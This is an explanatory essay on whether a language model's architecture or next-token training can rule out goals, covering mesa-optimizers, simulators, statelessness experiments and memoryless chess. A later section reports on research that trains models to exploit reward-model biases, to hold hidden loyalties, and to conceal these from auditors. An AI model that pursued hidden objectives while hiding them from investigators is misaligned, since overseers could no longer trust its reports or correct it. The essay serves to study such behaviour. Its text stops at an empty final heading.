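# Can a predictor's architecture or training objective rule out goals?

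## The claims, and what having a goal would mean

A predictor is a model trained to assign probabilities to data, such as the next word of a text. Large language models begin as predictors, and some researchers argue that predictors cannot have goals of their own, either because of their architecture or because of what their training rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason this matters for safety: staying switched on and gaining control over its surroundings will probably help an AI system achieve whatever goal it has, and both can bring it into conflict with people. If either the architecture or the training did rule out goals, this particular worry would not apply to predictors, however capable they became.

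### Prediction, loss and generation

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is all the text the model can use to compute its next output, which is a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. A forward pass is one run of the network from context to probabilities. The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during a forward pass.

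Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose that texts beginning "The cat sat on the" continue with "mat" 70% of the time and "floor" 30% of the time. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.36 on "mat" and 1.20 on "floor", for an average of 0.61. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has losses of 0.11 and 2.30, for an average of 0.76. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give the lowest average loss, so training moves the model towards the frequencies in the data. A language model that has had only this training, with no reinforcement learning or tuning as an assistant, is called a base model.

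A base model outputs only probabilities for the next token. To produce text, an ordinary program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again. This loop is called autoregressive generation. *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus about OpenAI's GPT models, stresses that people add the loop after training, and that during training the model never generates text or influences what it will read next.

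### Three things "has a goal" can mean

Someone who says that a machine has a goal may be referring to internal search, outcome-steering or persistence. Internal search is computation inside a network that generates options, scores them by some criterion and uses the scores to pick an output. Outcome-steering means that outputs change with circumstances so that the same outcome still comes about. Persistence means pursuing the same outcome over many outputs, or over many separate calls to the model.

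An ordinary device can have some of these properties without the others. A thermostat steers by turning the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so the temperature ends up near twenty degrees either way. It doesn't generate or score options. Steering takes only a single reading and a single flip of the switch, so persistence is a separate property, which the thermostat has because its dial stays where somebody left it.

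Given a newspaper chess position with White to play, a chess program searches through many continuations, scores them and prints a move. Nobody plays the move, so it doesn't affect any game. If the next position has Black to play, the program searches for Black's best move as thoroughly as it did for White's.

A sleepwalker who makes tea by a fixed routine would show persistence alone. She gets up, goes down to the kitchen, lifts the kettle, fills it and sets out a cup. If someone has moved the kettle, she grasps at air and still reaches for the tap. Her movements are all directed at making tea for several minutes, but she doesn't weigh alternatives or adjust when the routine can no longer produce it.

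Real systems mix the three. Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess program that searches a tree of moves with a neural network that proposes a move instantly, and they describe the network's skill as a form of implicit planning. Over a whole game, the network may steer very reliably towards a win without containing any recognisable search.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a statistical test for intention based on behaviour. A system passes if it reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would reach with only vanishingly small probability. A thermostat in a draughty house might pass a weaker version of this test.

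### Mesa-optimizers

Most discussion of hidden goals in trained networks uses terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The learning algorithm that trains a network is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is from a Greek word for below), and the criterion it searches by is its mesa-objective. A chess engine that programmers wrote by hand is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because no training process found it.

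The distinction matters because the two objectives can differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red, so rewarding it for reaching a door is the same as rewarding it for reaching something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently head for the red objects, although nobody meant to reward that.

Their definition covers only internal search, not the other two meanings. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The thermostat falls outside the definition for the same reason, however well it steers. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are ultimately worried about optimization towards some coherent but unsafe objective, and that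 it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

What counts as "search" is also unclear. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a winter 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, notes that the attention layer of a transformer (the network design behind most language models) could count as a search if the word is read literally, because the layer scans many inputs and reweights them. The post finds that reading unhelpful.

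There is also no agreed way to find out whether a given system has a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) say so at the outset of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, and their experiment illustrates the difficulty. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes one step at a time, with the whole grid in view as text. Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping start and goal, made no statistically significant difference to how well it did, as one would expect of outcome-steering. Then they placed a key in mazes that had no door to unlock. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. Where one of two equally short routes held a useless key, the model collected it in 67.3% of runs, and its success rate was 71.4%, against 75.5% in the same maze without the key.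 Someone who saw only those runs might have concluded that the model had a goal of collecting keys.

Arghal and colleagues also used probes (small classifiers that read a network's internal activations) and recovered a rough map of the maze and plans several moves long. This is evidence of plans, but it does not show a process that scores alternatives. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with both methods. Behavioural measures depend on the assumptions in their formal definition of a goal, and probes depend on what the internal states mean.

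### The predictor and its characters

A base model that reads the opening of a spy novel will probably continue it with a spy who has plans. The spy is a simulated character, meaning an author or agent whose behaviour the predictor reproduces. *Simulators* calls the model the simulator and its characters simulacra, and distinguishes them for several reasons. One network can write dialogue for two enemies in the same scene. The characters disappear when the scene changes. The continuation can also turn out badly for the character who is speaking. Ambitious villains in fiction tend to overreach and fall, so a good predictor of fiction will tend to write their downfall.

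janus puts the general point as the "prediction orthogonality thesis". A model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives at all, and with any degree of competence up to the limit of the model's own power. Nothing obliges a strong predictor to predict strong agents. Shown the record of a weak player's chess game, it should predict the blunder. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom janus quotes, compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or perhaps an engine that can drive them.

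*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) draws the line in much the same place. Its simulator is the base model plus autoregressive sampling and a user interface. The paper considers it inappropriate to ascribe goals to a dialogue agent, although a character can appear to have them. It also says that the distinction "starts to look a little moot" once the role-play can affect the world, for instance by sending email. The claims that follow are only about the predictor, and most of their defenders agree that a predictor without goals can still produce a character who has goals and does damage.

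### Who relies on such claims

One of those defenders is the pseudonymous writer porby, whose *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism" dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2. In the *FAQ*, a system is goal-agnostic if it meets two conditions. First, a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible probability of being a dangerously capable optimizer with preferences about the outside world that resist correction. Second, the system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. If one describes it as an agent that maximises a utility function, that function assigns value only to giving certain outputs for certain inputs.

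porby explains the need for the first condition with a toy. Take a machine with a switch. To the left it does nothing, to the right it tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. The combined machine has no unconditional preferences, since everything depends on the switch, but nobody would call it safe. In a broad language model the context plays the part of the switch, and porby's claim is that almost none of its very many positions select anything of the malevolent kind.

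A goal-agnostic system in this sense can play chess to win if the context calls for it, but it does not steer towards any one outcome in the world regardless of context. porby grants that the characters such a system simulates are not goal-agnostic, and suspects that tuning makes commercial assistants slightly less goal-agnostic. porby still sees about a 70% chance that some roughly goal-agnostic design can yield strongly superhuman capability in a usable form.

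Bengio's Scientist AI programme is more ambitious because it aims to build a predictor with no goals by design. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency rests on three pillars: affordances (what a system is able to do), intelligence, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. They argue that removing one pillar removes most of the risk of losing control. Scientist AI is meant to lack goal-directedness and have few affordances. Bengio and colleagues say that a language model trained only to model human text is not goal-directed either, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically make it goal-directed. They do not call the untuned model safe, though, because it could implicitly take on human-like agency by imitating people, so their long-term plan is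 to train Scientist AI from scratch to explain its data.

The 2026 paper turns this into a formal safety argument for the design's central predictor, and other proposals have begun to build on it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives such a predictor a supervisory role, forecasting an action's consequences before a separate layer decides whether to permit the action.

### The claims

Each claim has the form "the system has some property, therefore it has no goals." The property differs between claims, so the kind of goal it would have to exclude differs too.

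*The network stores nothing between one call and the next, so it has no goals.* This argument works only if storing nothing rules out the persistence that a goal requires. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that having a goal means having made an arbitrary choice of what to value, and that a system needs a persistent state to keep track of that choice. They therefore proposed that Scientist AI start afresh with each query, so that two identical queries get the same result. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues called this statelessness "a further mitigation" and relied mainly on other safeguards.

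*A forward pass has a fixed number of steps, therefore the network has no goals.* This argument is meant to rule out internal search, which seems to need as many steps as the problem demands. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* considers it very likely that transformers cannot run a variable-length search, such as a tree search, within a pass. But it does not conclude that they have no goals, and it holds that current models already optimize in a messy way. porby makes the related remark that current language models have little space between input and output for anything irrelevant to prediction.

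Some systems generate a whole output together rather than one token at a time. A diffusion model starts from noise and cleans up the whole sequence over several rounds. An energy-based model learns an energy function, which scores how badly an output fits an input, and generates by looking for an output with a low score. The claim is that *these systems settle an output as a whole, by making it fit, and therefore have no goals.* Looking for a low score is already a kind of search, so this property can hardly rule out search. It would have to rule out outcome-steering, so the output must be made to fit the input and the training data, and never some result in the world that it would help to bring about.

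*The outputs are samples from a Bayesian posterior, not choices, so the system has no goals.* A posterior is the set of probabilities one gets by updating a prior on the evidence. This claim too denies that the system steers outcomes. If the evidence fixes the probabilities, the consequences of giving an answer cannot affect the answer. Bengio and colleagues made the point in 2025 about a perfectly trained system, for which each query has one correct probability, so the system cannot select another to influence events. porby describes language models, more loosely, as approximating Bayesian inference.

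The last claim is about how the network was trained and leaves open what happens when it runs: *Training rewards accurate prediction and never the effects of a prediction, so the network has no goals.* This claim has the most to establish, because it would have to rule out outcome-steering and any internal search or persistence that serves an outcome in the world. Bengio and colleagues illustrated the idea in 2025 with a classifier. It has no preference among outcomes when trained on log-likelihood, the loss described above, but gains one if one class is artificially given twice the weight of another. The corresponding requirement in the 2026 paper is consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of deploying a prediction never influence which model is selected.

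## What a transformer keeps between one token and the next

A transformer keeps nothing from one token to the next that it could not recompute from the text so far. The claim that a network has no goals because it stores nothing between calls starts from this fact, but the fact rules out too little to support it.

### From context to next token

The context in the earlier example is "The cat sat on the", with each word as one token. The network turns each token into a vector, which in the small model Gemma 3-4B is a list of 2,560 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (34 in that model), and each layer adds something to them.

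A layer has two parts. In the attention part, each position takes in information from earlier positions. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the final "the", it multiplies that word's query with the key at each of the five positions, which gives five scores. It turns the scores into shares that add up to one and uses them to average the five values. The share that position p takes from position j is

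share(p, j) = softmax over j of (query p · key j) / √d

where d is the length of a query and softmax is the function that turns scores into shares. If "sat" gets a share of 0.6, its value makes up 60% of that average. The other part of the layer is a small network that processes each position on its own.

No position receives information from later ones, so the vectors at "cat" depend only on "The cat". After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next word, say 0.7 for "mat" and 0.3 for "floor". If the sampling program draws "mat", the next pass runs on six words.

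In the new pass, the keys and values for the first five words are the same as before, because they depend only on those words. Most systems therefore store them in a key-value cache and run the pass only for the new word. They don't cache the last layer's output vector, since no later position reads it. They don't keep the probabilities either, so the next pass receives "mat" but no record that "floor" had a 30% chance, although the network could recompute that from the first five words. The only new information in each round is the word drawn, which the program adds to the context.

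In Gemma 3-4B, the cache takes up 136 kilobytes for every token. But Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, point out that each key and value is a fixed function of the vector at its position, so the cache stores no independent information. They had six models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, write 30 tokens, always taking the most probable one. When they deleted the cache and recomputed everything from scratch, every token was the same. In layers that read only a recent window of the text, rebuilding a key also requires knowing its place in the window, which the model does not choose.

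### Statelessness, stated exactly

Write X for the tokens so far, S for all the network's activations (including the cache) and Y for the next token. With fixed weights, S = f(X). Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, draw the consequence in terms of entropy, H, which measures how uncertain an outcome is:

I(S; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | S, X) = 0

The quantity on the left is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much more an observer who already has the text can learn about the next token from the activations. It is zero because anyone who has the text and the weights can compute the activations. In the example, the odds are 70 to 30 whether or not the observer looks inside the network. This assumes the observer has unlimited time to calculate. A person who has only read the transcript may still learn a great deal from the activations.

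The text can also be recovered from the activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different contexts almost surely produce different activations at the last position, provided the transformer is initialized and trained in standard ways. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models, and they wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the activations. One can build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same vector, but otherwise the activations contain the same information as the text.

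Real hardware introduces a little noise, since adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result, but this noise doesn't give the network a place to store a choice from one token to the next.

### The argument that models cannot form hidden thoughts

Jahrens and Martinetz use this equation to make the most rigorous version of the "nothing persists" claim. They imagine asking a chatbot to play rock, paper, scissors and pick one without saying which. The chatbot replies that it has chosen. If it has, its probabilities for the next answer should now be concentrated on one of the three options.

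They define a thought as hidden information that influences the output probabilities and is not a deterministic function of the visible input. The last condition is meant to separate thoughts from reflexes, biases and character traits. Since a transformer's activations are a deterministic function of its input, it has no thoughts in this sense. An intention that a model formed silently at one token and acted on a hundred tokens later would be such a thought, so the same argument would rule it out.

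Jahrens and Martinetz's other argument is about training. Of the people who have begun this conversation in these words, some had rock in mind, some paper and some scissors, so a model gets the lowest loss by predicting the whole mixture. They therefore expect the probabilities to stay spread out even under a looser definition that counts deterministic thoughts. In their example, ChatGPT-4 said it had thought of an actor, and when the user gave up, it named Keanu Reeves. In another continuation of the same conversation, the user asked whether the actor was Keanu Reeves, and it said no.

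Their proposed repair is to put a random vector into the input at the start of each conversation and train the model to tie its choices to that vector. They say a random integer written into the text could also serve. But then the choice is again a function of the input, and if the integer counts as visible, the conditional mutual information is still zero. Whether the repaired model "thinks" would depend on whether the observer may read the integer, because the definition picks out secret randomness, which is not the same as sticking to a plan.

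### Asking a model to think of a number

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can retain information without writing it down. The user asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and not say it. A scripted reply confirmed that it had. The user then asked about one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" Huang and colleagues tested each of the ten numbers 200 times, in separate conversations, and added up the ten frequencies of "yes".

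If the model picked a number x before the question and answers honestly, it says yes to 4 exactly when x is 4. The chance of a yes to 4 is therefore the chance that x is 4, and so on for the other numbers. Since x has to be one of the ten,

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(x = 1) + … + P(x = 10) = 1

They tested 17 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek and several models that reason in text before they answer. Seven scored exactly zero because they answered no to every number from 1 to 10 after supposedly thinking of one. The yes answers were disproportionately for 7, which is also people's favourite.

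Huang and colleagues also tested the models with a magic trick. They told each model to think of four numbers, silently duplicate the list, then move and discard numbers as instructed until one was left. The steps guarantee that the last number equals one set aside earlier. The table gives both results for some of the models.

| Model | Sum of "yes" frequencies (should be 1) | Magic trick correct |
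|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.640 | 100% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.205 | 96.7% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.005 | 90.0% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0.030 | 36.0% |

Reasoning models did much better at the trick but no better at the number game. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the written reasoning, which works as a scratchpad. The trick works for any four numbers, so a model can make some up only when the user asks for the answer, work through the steps in writing and succeed without having held any numbers in mind.

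In a third test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked one of 60 objects and answered up to 250 questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A trial ended early if no object fitted all the answers. GPT-4o-mini lasted 41 questions on average and never reached 250. GPT-4o lasted 75 on average and reached 250 in 13.5% of trials. Huang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is retaining a hidden object between questions. But in their own control, they told GPT-4o the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, and it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of trials, so much of the failure must come from something else, such as trouble with long lists of comparisons.

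### Passing the test with nothing in mind

A sum near one does not show that a model is holding a number, because the sum can change with the range. GPT-4o's sum was 1.085 with one range, but 2.18 with numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 with numbers from 1 to 20.

There are also two ways a stateless model could score exactly one every time. It could always say yes to 7 and no to everything else. GPT-4o came close to this when Huang and colleagues lowered the temperature, a setting for how random the sampling is, to 0.1. It then said yes to 7 in 89.5% of runs, and its total was 0.985. Or the model could say yes to each number exactly as often as people think of it. If 30% of people who play this game think of 7, it would say yes to 7 in 30% of conversations, and the ten frequencies would add up to one because they do for people. So statelessness can't explain the zeros. Huang and colleagues suggest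 they occur because any single guess is probably wrong, which makes "no" the safe reply.

The same goes for a long guessing game in which the predictor answers questions about an object. A perfect predictor would assign each possible answer a probability equal to its frequency among players who had given the same earlier answers. Each sampled answer is added to the context and limits what can follow, so the predictor would contradict itself no more often than people do, even though it would have no object in mind until its answers had ruled out all but one.

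To catch a model that hasn't kept to one secret word in Hangman, one has to replay the game from the middle. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. After four turns, they copied the conversation, asked for the secret word in one copy, and in the others asked about each of five words that still fitted. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The models passed in 2% to 12% of runs when their reasoning was discarded after each turn, as is usual in chat systems, and in 82% to 98% when they could keep it.

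Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, made the point with newer models by telling Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE". At that stage every run had the same transcript and therefore the same activations, so the runs could not contain different choices. When he later asked for their choice, the models' answers were spread over the ten options. When he wrote a secret choice into the context instead, they recovered it in all 160 cases.

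### Commitments that the context determines

Statelessness does rule out a private choice that differs between two runs with identical contexts. For example, a model's random decision to mislead the user in one conversation cannot carry over to later tokens unless it leaves a trace in the text.

A model can keep a commitment that follows from the text without storing it. Suppose a model settles on "jazz" whenever a game opens with the words "Let's play Hangman!" At every turn it rereads the opening, arrives at "jazz" again and answers accordingly. A user who doesn't know the weights can't tell which word it is, and every replay gives the same one. Jahrens and Martinetz would call this a reflex, but the model would keep the same word for the whole game. A goal determined by the weights or the context could last in the same way.

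Baldelli and colleagues offer a theorem that seems to rule this out, but it assumes that the secret can differ while the conversation stays the same, which isn't true for the "jazz" model. They argue that an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot both leave the secret open and answer consistently. Their proof takes two words that fit the conversation so far and a question on which the words differ. The agent's answer has the same probabilities whichever word is the secret, so it must be wrong for one of them. With the "jazz" model, the user can't rule out the other word, but it was never going to be the secret.

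Whether models form such commitments depends on training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a similar guessing game and asked after each turn, in a separate copy, which target they had chosen. Even with sampling randomness turned off, GPT-4o changed its target on 43% of turns in the number version. After Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to stay close to its first answer, its rate of change fell from 36.8% to 14.0%, although about 95% of games still contained at least one change. The model was still far from reliable, but it improved with no change to its architecture.

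### Working out a state from the text

Transformers can be good at tracking something that the text determines but never states. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this with shuffles in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* The input lists successive rearrangements of three or five objects, and the model has to give the order of the objects after each one, which the input never contains.

Li and colleagues found no evidence that trained models track the shuffles as a person would, by remembering the current order and updating it each time. They trained probes to read the order from the activations at each layer, and copied activations between runs whose inputs differed only in the first shuffle to see which activations changed the answer. The results fitted a method that combines shuffles in groups. Given eight shuffles, the model works out the combined effect of each neighbouring pair,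 then of each four, then of all eight. The group size doubles with each round, so seven rounds are enough for the 100 shuffles in their training sequences. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used grouping for the rest.

The model computes the order at the hundredth shuffle from the listed shuffles and the partial results at earlier positions, not from a memory passed on from the ninety-ninth. It could recompute those partial results from the text. The order is as definite as if the model had stored it.

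The models in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences, after which their accuracy dropped steeply. Li and colleagues had trained these fairly small models specifically on shuffles. They found preliminary signs of the same methods when they phrased the shuffles as English instructions, but left open whether language models follow the events of an ordinary story this way.

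## How a goal can last without stored state

A stateless network can keep a goal in its weights or its context, as the "jazz" model kept its secret word in Hangman. A goal can also last in files or messages that a scaffold puts back into the context. A scaffold is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory or instructions. The table shows how each of these ways of keeping a goal would work for a cooking assistant.

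| Place | What it holds | What reads it | What erases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A disposition left by training, such as adding chocolate to every recipe | Every forward pass | Further training, or going back to older weights |
| Context | Text that states or implies an aim, such as a request for a chocolate-themed menu | The attention layers, at each new token | Starting a new conversation, or cutting old text to make room |
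| Outside storage | Notes, files or messages, such as a half-finished menu on a disk | The scaffold, which copies them into the context | Deleting the file, or never loading it |

A file affects the network only after the scaffold copies it into the context, where it works like any other text. It matters because it outlasts the conversation. The three places also differ in who can clear them. Any user can clear the context by starting a new conversation, but only someone with access to the weights can retrain them, and an agent may have left messages where the user doesn't know to look.

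### A chess player with no memory

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer that plays chess without any record of its earlier moves. They took positions from 10 million online games and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave them 15.3 billion estimates. The transformer learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, a short program uses the transformer to predict the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction.

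The network's input gives the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, which castling moves remain and a couple of counters, but no list of past moves and no plan. Apart from a little randomness in the first five moves of online games, the same position always produces the same move. The largest version reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right.

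Suppose a chess program attacks the enemy king and the opponent blocks the attack. The next position includes the block, so the program's network rates the moves afresh and the program picks the one with the best chance of winning. The aim of winning is in the weights and the rule for picking a move, and the progress is on the board. Over a whole game, this fixed function steers toward a win and keeps doing so after setbacks.

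Having no history weakens the network's play. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and the network can't tell from the current position that a repetition is approaching. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for moves that would complete a repetition, but the program still can't plan to avoid being forced into one. It also tends to switch between winning lines when it is far ahead. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves but began a line that took five, with no guarantee that it would continue that line on the next move. Occasionally it fails to win such games at all.

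Memory would stop the network from delaying checkmate, but better training data might too. Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced checkmate the same value, 100%, however many moves it took. If they had given faster checkmates higher values, a network that learned those values well would have moved closer to checkmate with each move, without remembering anything.

This network learned only to predict, but it predicted the estimates of Stockfish, an engine that searches for wins. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a smaller network to predict Stockfish's chosen move directly. It solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for a network of the same size that rated moves. One could say that Stockfish has the aim of winning and the network merely reproduces it, as a language model reproduces a simulated character, but the games would go the same way whether or not that is right.

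### Half a second of thought

A chess player can see nearly everything that matters on the board, but most long-term projects require more reasoning than anyone could do at a glance. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, habryka and dxu, two writers on AI alignment, discuss whether this is a problem for language models. habryka observes that most kinds of search repeat a step many times, which a forward pass doesn't seem to do. dxu replies that a human brain can also do only a finite amount of computation in half a second. People still carry out long plans, so they can't need to fit a whole plan into one such interval. dxu thinks the ability must come from recurrence, in which each short stretch of thinking builds on the last. A language model has this kind of loop when it reads back its own text.

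The comparison is loose, because brain activity carries over from one moment to the next, while a transformer passes on only the word it just produced. But it still answers the argument that a model can't pursue a long-term goal because a single forward pass is too short.

habryka's best reply is about training. Human thinking has had feedback over long stretches and many kinds of goal. Someone who keeps losing track of a problem learns to repeat it to themselves. A model trained on next tokens will repeat the problem only where the people in its data did so, even if repeating it more often would help. It also isn't rewarded for writing a token that is unlikely in itself but makes later ones easier to get right. habryka therefore calls current models "1-token reasoners".

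One commenter corrected part of this, pointing out that when a model makes a mistake on a late token, training also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, so the activations there become useful for later predictions. habryka accepted the correction and edited the dialogue. A narrower point still holds, because a model in training never receives its own predictions as input.

dxu's counterexample is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In training it examined 800 positions for each move, but it plays better still when it can examine many more. dxu infers that a skill learned at one length usually keeps working at greater lengths, and doubts that language models would be an exception. habryka would agree if the models had learned to reason over thousands of tokens in the first place. Both expect that a small amount of reinforcement learning could teach a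 model to keep restating its problem. In that case, dxu says, it would be fair to say that the base model had the dangerous capabilities all along.

habryka also says outright that models aren't architecturally incapable of long chains of reasoning, because text provides enough recurrence for thinking about long-term goals. By then the disagreement is about what next-token training rewards.

### Objectives trained into the weights

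Researchers have tested whether weights alone can hold a goal by training a goal into a model and then looking for it in new conversations. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. A reward model is a network that scores an assistant's replies during training, in place of a human judge. Four teams of people then investigated the model.

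Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model organism with Llama 3.3 70B, a transformer whose weights are public. They first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. Next they collected several replies to each of many ordinary requests, counted the biases each reply exploited, and trained the model to prefer the replies with the highest counts to those with the lowest. They kept five biases out of this stage by removing every example to which any of the five applied. Finally, they trained the model not to admit any of this when questioned.

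The held-out biases are the important test because the model had been trained on text about them but never rewarded for acting on them. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 100 requests for each of ten biases, five of them held out, and found that training had made the model exploit both the held-out biases and the others more often. The requests were separate conversations that didn't mention pleasing a reward model, so the tendency must have come from the weights. After the last stage of training, the model almost never disclosed this tendency to an automated interrogator, even one that had already been given that information.

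It is less clear whether this is one objective or a bundle of habits. As evidence for one objective, Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that became active both when the model applied several different biases and when it read the documents about them. But the feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text. They also gave the model news articles about a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. The model followed the preference only slightly more often when the articles attributed it to reward models than when they attributed it to someone else, and the difference could have been chance. In the original model, which used Anthropic's Haiku, the corresponding gap grew by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama version's objective seems to cover little beyond the biases it read about in training.

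For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced 56 Llama models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They trained some on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on 40,000 documents about made-up tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown it. They then trained all the models not to confess. When they tested the models, they told each one that it was PRISM-4 but didn't mention the behaviour. All 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, compared with 58.0% when it also had its best additional tool.

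In both projects the new behaviour came from an adapter, a set of changes added to the original weights. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a way to turn such a change up or down by mixing the two sets of weights:

W = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(trained)

The model has the full trained behaviour at q = 1 and is the original model at q = 0. The number of layers and how they connect do not change with q.

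Wang and colleagues use this method because training in a hidden behaviour often damages the rest of the model. They examined a published set of small models trained with secret rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality, but only 46.7% of its score on a test of whether their written reasoning still looked like the original's. Such models show that weights can hold an aim, but they are weak evidence about the aims ordinary training would produce.

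### Aims in the context and in files

An agent given a long task usually has its goal in the context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested this with a simulated hedge fund that language model agents had to run for maximum profit. Recent models mostly kept to the goal under pressure to abandon it. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and didn't return to it. If the goal had been fixed in the weights, another agent's record should have made little difference.

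An agent can also keep pursuing a goal by rereading its context. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift from their instructions levelled off over a conversation instead of growing with every turn, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. This makes sense if the instructions are still in the context, since the model can draw on their original wording for each new reply, as well as on the earlier replies that strayed from them.

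In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein describe how coding agents work through larger projects. The agent breaks the request into smaller aims, edits several files, runs tests and changes its approach when something fails. It often writes a list of steps and follows it. The model can start each call with no memory of earlier ones, as long as it can read the list and the files.

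The forum post *hierarchical goal induction with ethics* recommends, on moral grounds, an arrangement it calls stateless invocation. A scaffold keeps the history and the queue of actions, and calls the model whenever there is a decision to make. The model reads the history and its scratchpad, returns an action and stops. No run lasts beyond a single forward pass. But if the scratchpad contains an instruction to finish a bridge, the next run can continue the work, and so can a different model. Several models can also share a goal this way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on agents that coordinated through shared messages.

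Developers of many commercial agents don't publish the design of the network, so an agent's success on a long task can't prove that its network has no additional memory. But the scaffold would work without any, and the hidden-objective experiments used models whose design is public.

### The same architecture after different training

An architecture that ruled out goals would do so whatever its weights were. The Llama experiments show that Llama's architecture doesn't, because the original model and the trained one share it and only the trained one has the hidden objective. The number of layers, the attention mechanism and the lack of memory are the same in both models, so they can't explain the difference.

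These results don't show that prediction alone would have produced the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues started with a version of Llama already tuned as an assistant and rewarded it for exploiting biases. Many agents have also been trained with reinforcement learning. Someone who thinks a pure predictor would never acquire a goal can accept all these results.

The *AuditBench* models trained on documents come closer to being a counterexample, because they learned the behaviour from those documents through ordinary next-token prediction. But they too started from a tuned assistant, and when they were trained not to confess, the training data included more examples of the behaviour. The behaviour may also belong to PRISM-4, a character described in the documents, rather than to the predictor itself.

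### Are the outputs stable enough?

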